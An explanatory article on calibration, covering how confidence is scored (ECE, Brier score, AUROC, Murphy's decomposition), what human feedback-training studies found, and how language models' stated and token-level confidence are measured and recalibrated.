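# What human calibration training research implies for making language models calibrated

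## Calibration and how it is measured in people and language models

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If someone gives 80% confidence to a hundred answers, about eighty should be right. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, an early review of the research, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) called such a person overconfident if only 70% of the answers are right, and underconfident if 95% are. A single answer cannot show miscalibration, because 70% confidence in a statement that proves false may still have been sensible. Miscalibration is clear when someone gives 70% to 10,000 statements and only 25 are true.

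Many decisions rest on such probabilities, including a doctor's estimate of the chance of pneumonia, an intelligence estimate, and a guess at what a project will cost. Psychologists were already training people to be better calibrated in 1958. Calibration also matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they answer almost any question fluently and users who cannot check an answer need some sign of how far to rely on it. AI developers now train models to be calibrated too. Whether the older research can guide this work depends partly on whether the two measure the same thing.

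### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a person answers ten trivia questions and states their confidence in each answer. They are 90% confident in five answers, and four of these are right. They are 60% confident in the other five, and two of these are right. Their accuracy is 60% and their mean confidence is 75%, so they are overconfident by 15 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence ("bins"), weighted by the size of each group. Here the gap is 10 points in the 90% group and 20 points in the 60% group, and each group holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.15. This equals the overall overconfidence only because confidence is too high in both groups. If it were too high in one and too low in the other, the gaps would partly cancel in the overall figure but not in ECE.

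The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose someone gives five answers at 90% confidence, four of them right, and five at 60%, two of them right. At 90%, each right answer adds 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. These add up to 2.25, so the mean over ten answers is 0.225. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe.

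AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of these bets that win, counting a tie as half a win. The ten answers allow 24 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. AUROC is therefore 17 out of 24, or 0.71, where 0.5 means no discrimination. Lowering every confidence by 15 points would leave AUROC at 0.71, because it depends only on the order of the confidences.

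Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that AUROC is also flawed because it changes with the difficulty of the task, so the same person looks better at judging their own answers on an easy test than on a hard one. In the extreme case, someone who guesses blindly on two-choice questions gets half of them right by luck and couldn't tell the lucky guesses from the others, however good their insight. Fleming and Lau prefer a measure that compares a person's discrimination with the best anyone could achieve at that level of performance.

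### Murphy's decomposition and the newborn

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Group the N answers by stated confidence. In group k there are nₖ answers with confidence pₖ, and a share aₖ of them is correct; the share correct overall is a. Then:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is calibration error. The second is discrimination, which is subtracted because it improves the score. The third is the variability of the outcomes. Meteorologists call these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. For the ten answers, they are 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240, which again gives 0.225.

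Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the terms by replacing one set of forecasts with another. Replacing each confidence with the share of answers that were right at that level changes 90% to 80% and 60% to 40%. This lowers the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.200, and the drop of 0.025 is the calibration term. Replacing all ten confidences with the overall accuracy, 60%, gives a score of 0.240. The discrimination term is the difference between this score and 0.200, which is 0.040. The decomposition is exact only if all the answers in a group have the same confidence. Researchers who pool, say, everything between 80% and 90% can be left with a small remainder.

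The flat 60% forecast has an ECE of zero, yet its Brier score is worse than the overconfident person's. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow a purer case from Liberman and Tversky, in which a doctor always gives a 50% chance that a newborn will be a boy. About half of newborns are boys, so the doctor is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish boys from girls. A second doctor who says 100% or 0% might be wrong fairly often and still give parents more information.

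The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that a statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but cannot improve discrimination. To discriminate better, a forecaster needs a better way of telling cases apart.

The third term depends on the climate when someone forecasts rain, but in a quiz it depends partly on the person answering. Lichtenstein and colleagues observe that when people first choose an answer and then rate it, this term reflects how often they choose correctly, and the researchers suggest calling it "knowledge". A person's Brier score can therefore improve a good deal without any change in how they judge uncertainty.

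### Two tasks for people

In one standard laboratory task, people choose between two answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and then rate how confident they are that they chose correctly. Confidence runs from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%, since anyone less than 50% confident should have chosen the other answer. In 1973 Hazard and Peterson gave fifty such questions to forty members of the US armed forces and found substantial overconfidence. A later study of British undergraduates used different questions and found very similar results.

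The choice of questions can distort measured calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn against relying on a few questions, because some, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, mislead nearly everyone, and good calibration on them is impossible. Difficulty also affects the result, because people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which is called the hard-easy effect.

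In the other standard task, a person gives a low and a high figure for a quantity, such as the population of Brazil, and should be 90% sure that the true value lies between them. Over many questions, a calibrated person's ranges contain the true value 90% of the time. People usually make their ranges much too narrow. Many of the early experiments used 98% ranges, which should miss 2% of the time, but Lichtenstein and colleagues report that 20 to 50% of the true values fell outside. This task also has a version of the newborn problem, since a person could get a 90% hit rate by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one tiny one.

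### Where a model's confidence can be read

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen to teach some behaviour, such as following instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

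Researchers read a model's confidence in three main places:

- **Token probabilities.** The model computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B is its confidence in option B.
- **Agreement between repeated answers.** The researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling. If eight answers out of ten agree, self-consistency is 80%.
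- **Stated confidence.** The model writes "80%" or "I'm fairly sure" along with its answer.

Ordinary users see only stated confidence. Many companies do not give access to token probabilities, and generating repeated answers multiplies the cost. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict, for instance, whether the answer will be correct.

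People have something like the second source too. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) cites the psychologist Asher Koriat's theory that a person feels sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with one another.

### Early evidence of usable signals

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at the AI company Anthropic. Most had only been pretrained. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest model assigned to options closely matched how often those options were correct, and calibration generally improved with model size. The results depended heavily on the format, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both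 accuracy and calibration.

They then tested open questions by having the model write an answer, showing it that answer again as a "proposed answer", and asking it to choose "true" or "false". They used the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. This probability was typically near 50% and poorly calibrated when the prompt had no worked examples, but became reasonably calibrated with twenty. The examples seem to have improved calibration much more than AUROC, which measures how well the model's confidence separates good answers from bad. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them further improved performance on short answers.

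In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled thirty answers and used the share of correct ones as the target. On new trivia questions, the predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. On subjects outside the training, AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic, 0.69 for programming and 0.61 for supplying the last word of a passage. Predictions on these subjects were often poorly calibrated, mostly because they were too low.

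A model could do well on this test without self-knowledge by learning which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues partly addressed this concern by comparing two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so at least part of what they learned seems to be specific to the model.

They also looked briefly at a model after reinforcement learning from human preferences, and its probabilities appeared very miscalibrated. Adjusting the temperature, a setting that flattens all of a model's probabilities together, largely fixed this on three tests. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) covers models from several companies. Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained, even small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but later training and step-by-step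 reasoning could break that calibration.

### How far stated confidence lags behind

Useful signals inside a model do little to help users if its stated confidence doesn't reflect them. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence in four models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80. Confidence stated as a number scored between 0.51 and 0.68, and the low end is hardly better than chance. Stated confidence was usually better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer or withdraw it when shown it again later than at predicting whether the answer was correct.

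Stated confidence is also often far too high overall. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, while probes on the same questions reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. The paper attributes this to a "readout failure" rather than missing information.

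Other models have a milder problem. Sarfati and colleagues studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. Its stated confidence ranked forecasts as well as a probe did, with an AUROC of about 0.76 for both. But the stated numbers were poorly scaled, with an ECE of 0.093 against the probe's 0.044. When the model said 75%, it was right 44% of the time.

In the same study, the stated confidence of two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, did worse than their probes on both AUROC and ECE. AUROC was 0.67 and 0.69 for stated confidence, against 0.77 and 0.78 for the probes. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's advantage in AUROC was no longer clearly above zero once the researchers removed forecasts whose reasoning had given away the answer early. The ECE comparison also somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained on almost 12,000 forecasts marked right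 or wrong, while the models' stated confidence had no such correction.

A confidence signal can have a lower ECE than another and still be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared signals from small Qwen models on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement between repeated answers. But agreement had twice the discrimination term in Murphy's decomposition and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). After recalibration, stated confidence stayed close to the models' average accuracy, much like the doctor with the newborns. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, where the gap may be different.

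### Three ways to improve

A score can improve after training for quite different reasons. The table shows the ten trivia answers from before, with one thing changed at a time.

| What changes | Right answers at each confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 of 5 at 90%, 2 of 5 at 60% | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Use of the scale: every confidence drops 15 points | 4 of 5 at 75%, 2 of 5 at 45% | 0.203 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
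| Self-monitoring: confidence tracks right answers better | 5 of 5 at 90%, 1 of 5 at 60% | 0.165 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Knowledge: two more answers are right | 5 of 5 at 90%, 3 of 5 at 60% | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

In this example, the ECE gets worse when the person becomes better at self-monitoring, which means judging how likely each answer is to be right, because they have not yet adjusted their stated confidence to match. Extra knowledge improves every score, even though the person has learned nothing about their own uncertainty. Lowering every confidence is the simplest change and removes two thirds of the ECE, but the same habit would make the person underconfident on an easier quiz.

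Measuring accuracy helps separate these cases. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence better. Its ECE fell by 0.57 and its AUROC rose by 0.17 while its accuracy hardly changed, so new knowledge cannot explain the gain. Few training studies of people or models are as easy to interpret. The question for each training method is whether it changes how a person or model uses the probability scale, how well they monitor their own answers, or only how much they know about the subject.

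## What feedback teaches people about their own confidence

The usual way to train calibration is to give people feedback, and Stone and Opel distinguish three kinds. Suppose a doctor estimates each patient's chance of having pneumonia. With outcome feedback, the doctor learns whether a particular patient had it. With performance feedback, the doctor gets a summary of many estimates, for instance that only 60% of the patients given an 80% chance had the disease. With environmental feedback, the doctor learns about pneumonia itself, for instance that it is associated with a high fever.

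Even ten outcomes carry little information about calibration. Suppose someone says 80% but is right only 65% of the time. A perfectly calibrated person would get six or fewer of ten such answers right about one time in eight, but would get 65 or fewer of a hundred right less than one time in a thousand. To notice the problem from outcomes alone, people have to remember their stated confidence and group their answers by it. A performance report does this for them, but it doesn't help them tell which of their next 80% answers will be wrong. Environmental feedback can help with that, but it doesn't show them how far to trust the new knowledge.

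### One report after 200 questions

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) ran perhaps the most intensive test of performance feedback. In the first of two experiments, people attended 11 sessions and answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each. After every session they received a report with their Brier score, their overconfidence and a calibration graph, which plots stated confidence against the share of correct answers. They then discussed it with an experimenter for five to ten minutes.

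Calibration improved considerably, almost all of it right after the first report. The other ten sessions, with 2,000 more questions, added very little. In the second experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff cut the training to three sessions and saw the same pattern.

The sudden gain suggests that people mainly changed how they used the probability scale. They could learn a fact such as "my 90% answers are right 75% of the time" from a single report, and 200 answers are enough to establish it roughly. Getting better at telling their good answers from their bad ones would probably have come slowly, with practice. Stone and Opel found that feedback did not improve this ability, called discrimination, which supports the same interpretation.

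The training carried over modestly to several related probability tasks but not to two others. About a third of the subjects appeared to use probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before any training, so the average gain includes people who had almost nothing to learn. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff said they did not know why the training worked so well, why it did not always generalize, or why some people needed none.

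*Overconfidence* (Pulford and Colman, 1997) points out that the subjects were only 12 acquaintances of the experimenters, and that people in everyday life never receive statistical reports of this kind.

### Football games and share prices

*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared several kinds of feedback on forecasts of college football games. People made 55 forecasts in each of four weekly sessions and received feedback before the last three. One group saw only the previous week's forecasts next to the actual scores. The other groups got feedback on their calibration, their discrimination, or a different breakdown of the Brier score that includes average bias and the noise in a person's forecasts.

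Calibration feedback improved calibration and made people less prone to give probabilities that were too high. The improvement again came in one step, this time between the second and third sessions, after people had received two reports. A report based on 55 games gives a much rougher picture of a person's calibration than one based on 200 questions, which may be why one report wasn't enough.

Outcome feedback had very little effect in Benson and Önkal's study. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, note that the calibration and Brier score of the group given this feedback got worse over the four weeks, while the group's bias shrank. The study had no group without feedback, so the outcomes may not have caused either change.

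Discrimination feedback did hardly any better than outcome feedback. This is not surprising, since a forecaster who learns that their 90% picks win no more often than their 60% picks still doesn't know which teams will win. Performance feedback did lead people to switch from two-digit probabilities to one-digit ones (0.7 instead of 0.73, say), and those who got calibration or discrimination feedback also used fewer different numbers.

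Performance feedback had somewhat more effect in *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (Önkal and Muradoğlu, 1995), a study of 68 business students in Turkey. Every week for four weeks, the students divided their probability among six ranges of price change for each of 34 shares. Afterwards, 19 students saw only the closing prices, 24 also saw the actual changes marked beside their own probabilities, and 25 received all of this plus an overall score and a calibration report.

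Median calibration error fell in every group, from 0.061 to 0.035 with closing prices alone and from 0.078 to 0.029 with the full report. Some of this drop was due to chance differences between the weeks. A forecaster who always gave the six ranges equal probabilities would have seen their error fall from 0.079 to 0.057 without learning anything, and the closing-price group improved only slightly more than that.

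By the last week, only the group with the full report had a better overall score than this uninformed forecaster (0.818 against 0.833, where lower is better). Its members also gave somewhat higher probabilities to the ranges that occurred than they had at the start, a gain in discrimination. But they had seen outcomes as well as scores, so the scores may not have caused the improvement.

### Two kinds of feedback on one task

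Earlier researchers had tested performance feedback and environmental feedback on different tasks, so Stone and Opel tested both on the same one, art history. Eighty-four undergraduates who knew little about art saw 100 slides before training and 100 new ones after it, and gave the probability that each work came from the later of two named periods. Half the slides in each set were hard and half were easy.

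The 29 students in the performance group each received their own calibration graph and a few minutes of advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities unless they were justified. The 30 students in the environmental group heard a half-hour lecture on the features of each period and practised on 20 of the earlier slides. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task. The table gives the averages before and after training. Overconfidence is in percentage points, and discrimination is the term from Murphy's decomposition.

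| | Performance feedback | Environmental feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Discrimination, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Discrimination, easy slides | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |
| Correct, hard slides | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
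| Correct, easy slides | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but left discrimination roughly unchanged. Environmental feedback improved discrimination but nearly tripled overconfidence on the easy slides. Stone and Opel conclude that calibration and discrimination are separate skills that need separate training.

The evidence for this conclusion is stronger on the hard slides than on the easy ones. Compared with the group without feedback, the performance group's drop in overconfidence was barely significant on the hard slides and not significant on the easy ones. The environmental group's gain in discrimination was clear on the hard slides, but on the easy slides the untrained students improved almost as much.

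Stone and Opel also found that after training, students in the other two groups chose 0% and 100% more than any other answer, and these were generally their worst-calibrated answers. The performance group rarely chose them and mostly stayed between 30% and 70%. At any given probability, its answers on the hard slides were only slightly better calibrated than the other groups'. The performance group's students had learned a confidence shift, a general lowering of confidence that does not depend on which answers are right. On the easy slides, this shift made them slightly underconfident.

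The lecture improved the students' discrimination, which here means telling later works from earlier ones, so they became better at art history rather than at monitoring their own knowledge. Their confidence rose faster than their accuracy. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecture presented the features of each period as near-certain rules, and that the students therefore reasonably assumed they could now answer most of the questions.

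An earlier experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, on telling European from American handwriting, had the opposite result. People who studied samples got 71% right, against 51% for those who did not, and they were less overconfident. They had to work out their own rules, which may have kept their expectations lower. Their lower overconfidence may also be due to the hard-easy effect, since the training had made the task easier.

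### The exception

Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988), in *Performance feedback improves the resolution of confidence judgments*, found that feedback improved discrimination ("resolution") but not calibration, the reverse of the usual pattern. Over four weeks, they gave some people detailed statistics about their performance on a similar test the week before, and gave others no feedback.

Stone and Opel think the method may have produced this result. Sharp and colleagues asked people to supply their own answers instead of choosing between two, and excluded unanswered questions from the analysis. More than a third of the questions went unanswered, so each person contributed few judgments. Sharp and colleagues suggested that the feedback might have made people nervous about being evaluated, and that they might have responded by using more points on the probability scale.

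A scale with more points can by itself raise the discrimination score, because the score depends on the share of answers that are correct at each confidence level. If someone never uses the same number twice, each level holds one answer, so its share correct is either 0 or 1. The person gets the highest possible score even if the numbers are random. With a few answers at each level, the effect is smaller but still present.

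This explanation is plausible, but Stone and Opel did not test it. Benson and Önkal's subjects used fewer numbers after feedback, which by the same arithmetic would tend to lower the discrimination score and could have hidden a small real improvement.

### Feedback after every answer

Pulford and Colman tested the simplest sort of outcome feedback by reading 20 trivia questions to each of 150 students, who wrote down an answer and their confidence in it. Half the students heard the correct answer after each question. The feedback had no significant effect on confidence, accuracy or overconfidence, whether the questions were hard, medium or easy. On the hard questions, overconfidence fell from between 13 and 18 points in the first half of the test to close to zero in the second half, with or without feedback, probably because the students noticed for themselves that they were doing badly.

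Outcome feedback can have a large effect when it comes as a surprise. Stone and Opel describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues, who gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. People who then learned the answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who didn't were overconfident. In a study by Stankov and Crawford, outcome feedback on a vocabulary test increased overconfidence, presumably because people felt they were doing well. Stone and Opel argue that outcome feedback helps only as far as it gives people an accurate idea of their overall performance, acting as a crude performance report.

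In *Context, Feedback, and the Calibration and Resolution of Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* (Petrusic and Baranski, 1997), feedback after each judgment improved calibration when the task was mostly hard and worsened it when the task was mostly easy. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones (the hard-easy effect), so a general lowering of confidence would produce this pattern.

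Niu and Harvey also find that, in earlier studies, outcome feedback tended to reduce bias when the questions were related, such as a series about which of two causes of death is more common, and tended not to when they were a mixture of general knowledge. When questions are related, the outcome of one gives people information about the next. The one exception they found, a study by Zakay, had ten people in each group and a barely significant result.

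In their own first experiment, which used related questions, 87 people saw ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries. They forecast each country's inflation for the next year and stated how likely their forecast was to fall within 20% of the true figure. One group saw the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts, and nobody saw any after the last ten. With feedback, overconfidence was 24 points in both halves. Without it, overconfidence rose from 29 points to 38, apparently because people assumed that practice was making them better. So feedback mainly stopped overconfidence from growing, and this benefit remained after the feedback ended.

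In a second experiment with 388 people, Niu and Harvey varied feedback during the first ten forecasts, so that people got it after every forecast, every second one, every fifth one or not at all. Feedback lowered overconfidence by about 4 points on average, and more frequent feedback did not lower it further. People who received averages over several forecasts were 5 points more overconfident than those who received plain outcomes. But these averages summarised errors in the inflation forecasts rather than comparing confidence with accuracy, so this result is not evidence against calibration reports.

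In both experiments, feedback reduced overconfidence by about the same amount whether a country's inflation was hard or easy to predict. With or without feedback, people were far more overconfident about the hard countries. People who received feedback had a better idea of how often they would succeed overall, but they were no better at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of each case.

The second half followed immediately, so these experiments do not show whether the gains would last for weeks or months. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) did go back to people they had trained.

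### Automated training

A personal discussion of each report is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the training. In *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023) gave people automated individual feedback on their forecasts of baseball games and, in a second experiment, of whether players would go over the limit in a modified version of blackjack. The training lowered confidence in both experiments, and in the blackjack experiment it also reduced overconfidence and improved calibration.

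*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) is an exploratory study of a tournament in which 153 business students made 52 college football forecasts over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the app's training took less than half an hour. It reduced overconfidence and improved calibration, both modestly.

The largest trial, *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025), included two experiments, in which 610 and 871 people judged which of two urban areas had more inhabitants. One group learned after each answer whether it was right, and after each block what percentage they had got right. Another group also received a score for each probability they stated and, after each block, a measure of their overall overconfidence or underconfidence.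 Neither group became better calibrated than people without feedback.

This seriously challenges the older results, because the samples were far larger and the second group received the kind of information that had worked before. Martin and Mandel note that successful training has usually involved intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. A facilitator can explain a graph and make sure the person knows what to change, as Stone and Opel did when they asked students to repeat the advice. But the baseball and blackjack experiments had some success with automated feedback, so a facilitator can't be essential.

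Lowering people's confidence does not necessarily improve their calibration. When Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999) told participants that they were overconfident, the participants became less confident overall, but their calibration and discrimination did not improve.

### When a rational judge should expect to be calibrated

In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) asked whether a rational person should expect to be calibrated. They considered a coherent judge, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and change correctly with new evidence. If such a judge learns each outcome before assessing the next event, as a weather forecaster roughly does, the judge should always expect to be calibrated.

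Without outcome feedback, the condition for expecting to be calibrated is much stricter. Kadane and Lichtenstein consider exchangeable events, whose order makes no difference to the judge. Without feedback, the judge should expect to be calibrated on such events only if the judge considers them independent, so that learning how some turned out would not change the judge's probabilities for the others.

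Without feedback, a judge can give the right probability every time and still be badly calibrated. For example, a box holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it a thousand times, and a judge gives a probability of heads for each toss without seeing any results. The right answer is 60% every time, but the share of heads will be close to either 80% or 40%, so the judge can be almost certain of being badly calibrated, without knowing in which direction. A judge who sees each toss before predicting the next will soon work out which coin it is and switch to 80% or 40%. If both coins landed heads 60% of the time, the tosses would be independent for the judge, who could say 60% throughout and be well calibrated.

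A quiz is often like the box. People may not know how good they are at geography, or whether the examiner likes trick questions, and either of these affects many answers at once, so their answers aren't independent. *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* argues that people who doubt their own calibration never see any two events as independent.

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, describes a forecaster who estimates seemingly unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. He then learns that 80% of the true values in a very large set were above his estimates. If he really considered the quantities independent, this news should not affect his next estimate, but most people would surely raise theirs.

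Kadane and Lichtenstein did not think their argument overturned the laboratory findings of overconfidence, although nobody had tested whether subjects saw the questions as independent. But they suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated might be misplaced.

Their argument could also explain the sudden gains from training. Getting a report on 200 answers is like seeing 200 tosses of a coin. The tosses are largely enough to identify the coin, so later reports add little, but they give no certainty about a different coin. A perfectly coherent judge would therefore improve in one step and might not carry the improvement over to another task.

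In *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (2013), Kadane and Fischhoff showed that a rule for correcting people's probabilities based only on the number stated, such as "treat every 80% as 70%", cannot keep coherent probabilities coherent unless it changes nothing. Suppose ten horses in a race each have a 10% chance of winning. The chance that one of eight named horses wins is 80%, which the rule lowers to 70%. But the rule must give all ten horses the same corrected chance, and those chances must add up to 100%, so each stays at 10%. The eight horses then have an 80% chance between them, which contradicts the 70%.

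The advice that Stone and Opel gave their students is consistent with the proof. Changing 80% and 20% to 70% and 30% is coherent on a question with two possible answers, but applying the same conversion to every kind of event produces incoherent probabilities.

Kadane and Fischhoff accept that people's numbers may not be coherent probabilities, and that correcting them could then make them more useful. But because of the hard-easy effect, the correction would have to come from a very similar task. They think it is better to get well-calibrated answers in the first place, by giving people prompt, unambiguous feedback and clear incentives to be candid about their uncertainty.

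## Giving language models feedback on their past confidence

Steyvers and Peters count improvement through training among the similarities between people and language models. Each of the three kinds of feedback in the human studies has a rough counterpart in models:

| Feedback | What a person receives | Nearest counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether an answer was right | A right-or-wrong label for each of the model's answers |
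| Performance | A summary of past confidence against accuracy | The same summary in the prompt, or a correction fitted to past answers |
| Environmental | Facts about the subject | Documents or worked examples in the prompt, or further training on the subject |

Giving a model feedback in its prompt is only loosely comparable to giving a person feedback, mainly because a model's weights (its adjustable numbers) change only when someone trains it. A person who has read one calibration report may remember it the next day, but the report affects a model's answers only while it is in the prompt.

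Labels also work differently in training than outcome feedback does for people, because training doesn't require remembering past answers and sorting them by confidence. A training algorithm raises the model's confidence a little after each right answer and lowers it a little after each wrong one. Over thousands of labels, the confidence moves towards the share of similar questions that the model gets right. The small effect of outcome feedback on people is therefore no reason to expect labels to have a small effect on models.

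Developers can also build performance feedback into training. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) ranks a model's answers partly by how well the model judged its own performance, then trains the model towards the higher-ranked answers.

Worked examples in a prompt mostly act as environmental feedback. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) gave models a few labelled examples of a classification task, such as spotting toxic comments. More examples usually made the models more accurate but improved their calibration only mildly, and sometimes worsened it. Stone and Opel's art history lecture had a similar result, because it taught students the subject without showing them how much to trust what they had learned.

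### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The simplest way to use a model's performance record is post-hoc recalibration, which corrects the model's confidences without retraining the model or giving it feedback. Someone fits a correction to its past confidences and results, then applies it to every new confidence. An employer does the same thing when they learn to read a forecaster's 90% as 75%.

Temperature scaling is the most common correction. For a yes-or-no judgment, it converts the confidence to odds and raises them to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. If T is 2, it takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. A confidence of 60% becomes 55%, and 50% stays the same. The alternative is to fit a more flexible curve.

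The table applies both of them to the ten trivia answers from earlier. Four of the five answers given with 90% confidence were right, as were two of the five given with 60% confidence.

| Correction | 90% becomes | 60% becomes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Temperature of 2 | 75% | 55% | 0.10 | 0.213 | 0.71 |
| Fitted curve | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

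No temperature can fix the second group, because fixing it would mean moving 60% to the other side of 50%. The curve fits these ten answers perfectly, but we shouldn't expect it to fit the next ten, because fitting a flexible curve takes far more data than fitting a single temperature.

Dhar and colleagues corrected models' probabilities using only the labelled examples already in the prompt. The model assigns probabilities to each example before it reads the label, so the examples provide a small record of its past confidence and results. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, fitting a temperature to this record cut average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.257 to 0.091. A small separate network, trained on the records of three other models, reduced it to 0.072. Across three models with 5 to 15 examples, isotonic regression, which fits a very flexible curve, left an ECE of 0.111,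 about twice the network's 0.054.

### Why the ranking stays the same

AUROC was 0.71 in every row of the table because it depends only on the order of the confidences. A strictly increasing correction always turns a higher old confidence into a higher new one, and equal confidences stay equal. Every comparison between the confidence of a right answer and that of a wrong one therefore has the same result as before, so AUROC cannot change.

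The discrimination term in Murphy's decomposition doesn't change either, because the same answers still share a confidence level. So any improvement in the Brier score has to come from the calibration term, which is only 0.025 for the ten answers.

The argument applies to corrections that use only the old confidence. A correction curve with flat stretches gives some different confidences the same value, which can change AUROC slightly. Temperature scaling can also change how questions rank by confidence when some have more than two options, because the result depends on the probabilities of all the options. Suppose a model gives 64% to its top option and 12% to each of three others on one question, and gives 60% and 40% to the two options on another. At a temperature of 2, the 64% falls to 43%, while the 60% falls only to 55%.

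Low ECE and poor discrimination often go together. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods based on temperature scaling on the language model Qwen2.5-7B. On question sets like those used to fit the methods, average ECE was 0.06 and 0.10, compared with 0.37 for the model's stated confidence. But AUROC was only 0.59 and 0.68, compared with 0.67 for stated confidence. The fitted temperatures were mostly between 5 and 10, and a temperature of 10 turns a 99% "yes" into 61%. The methods had lowered confidence on all the questions until it was close to the model's average accuracy.

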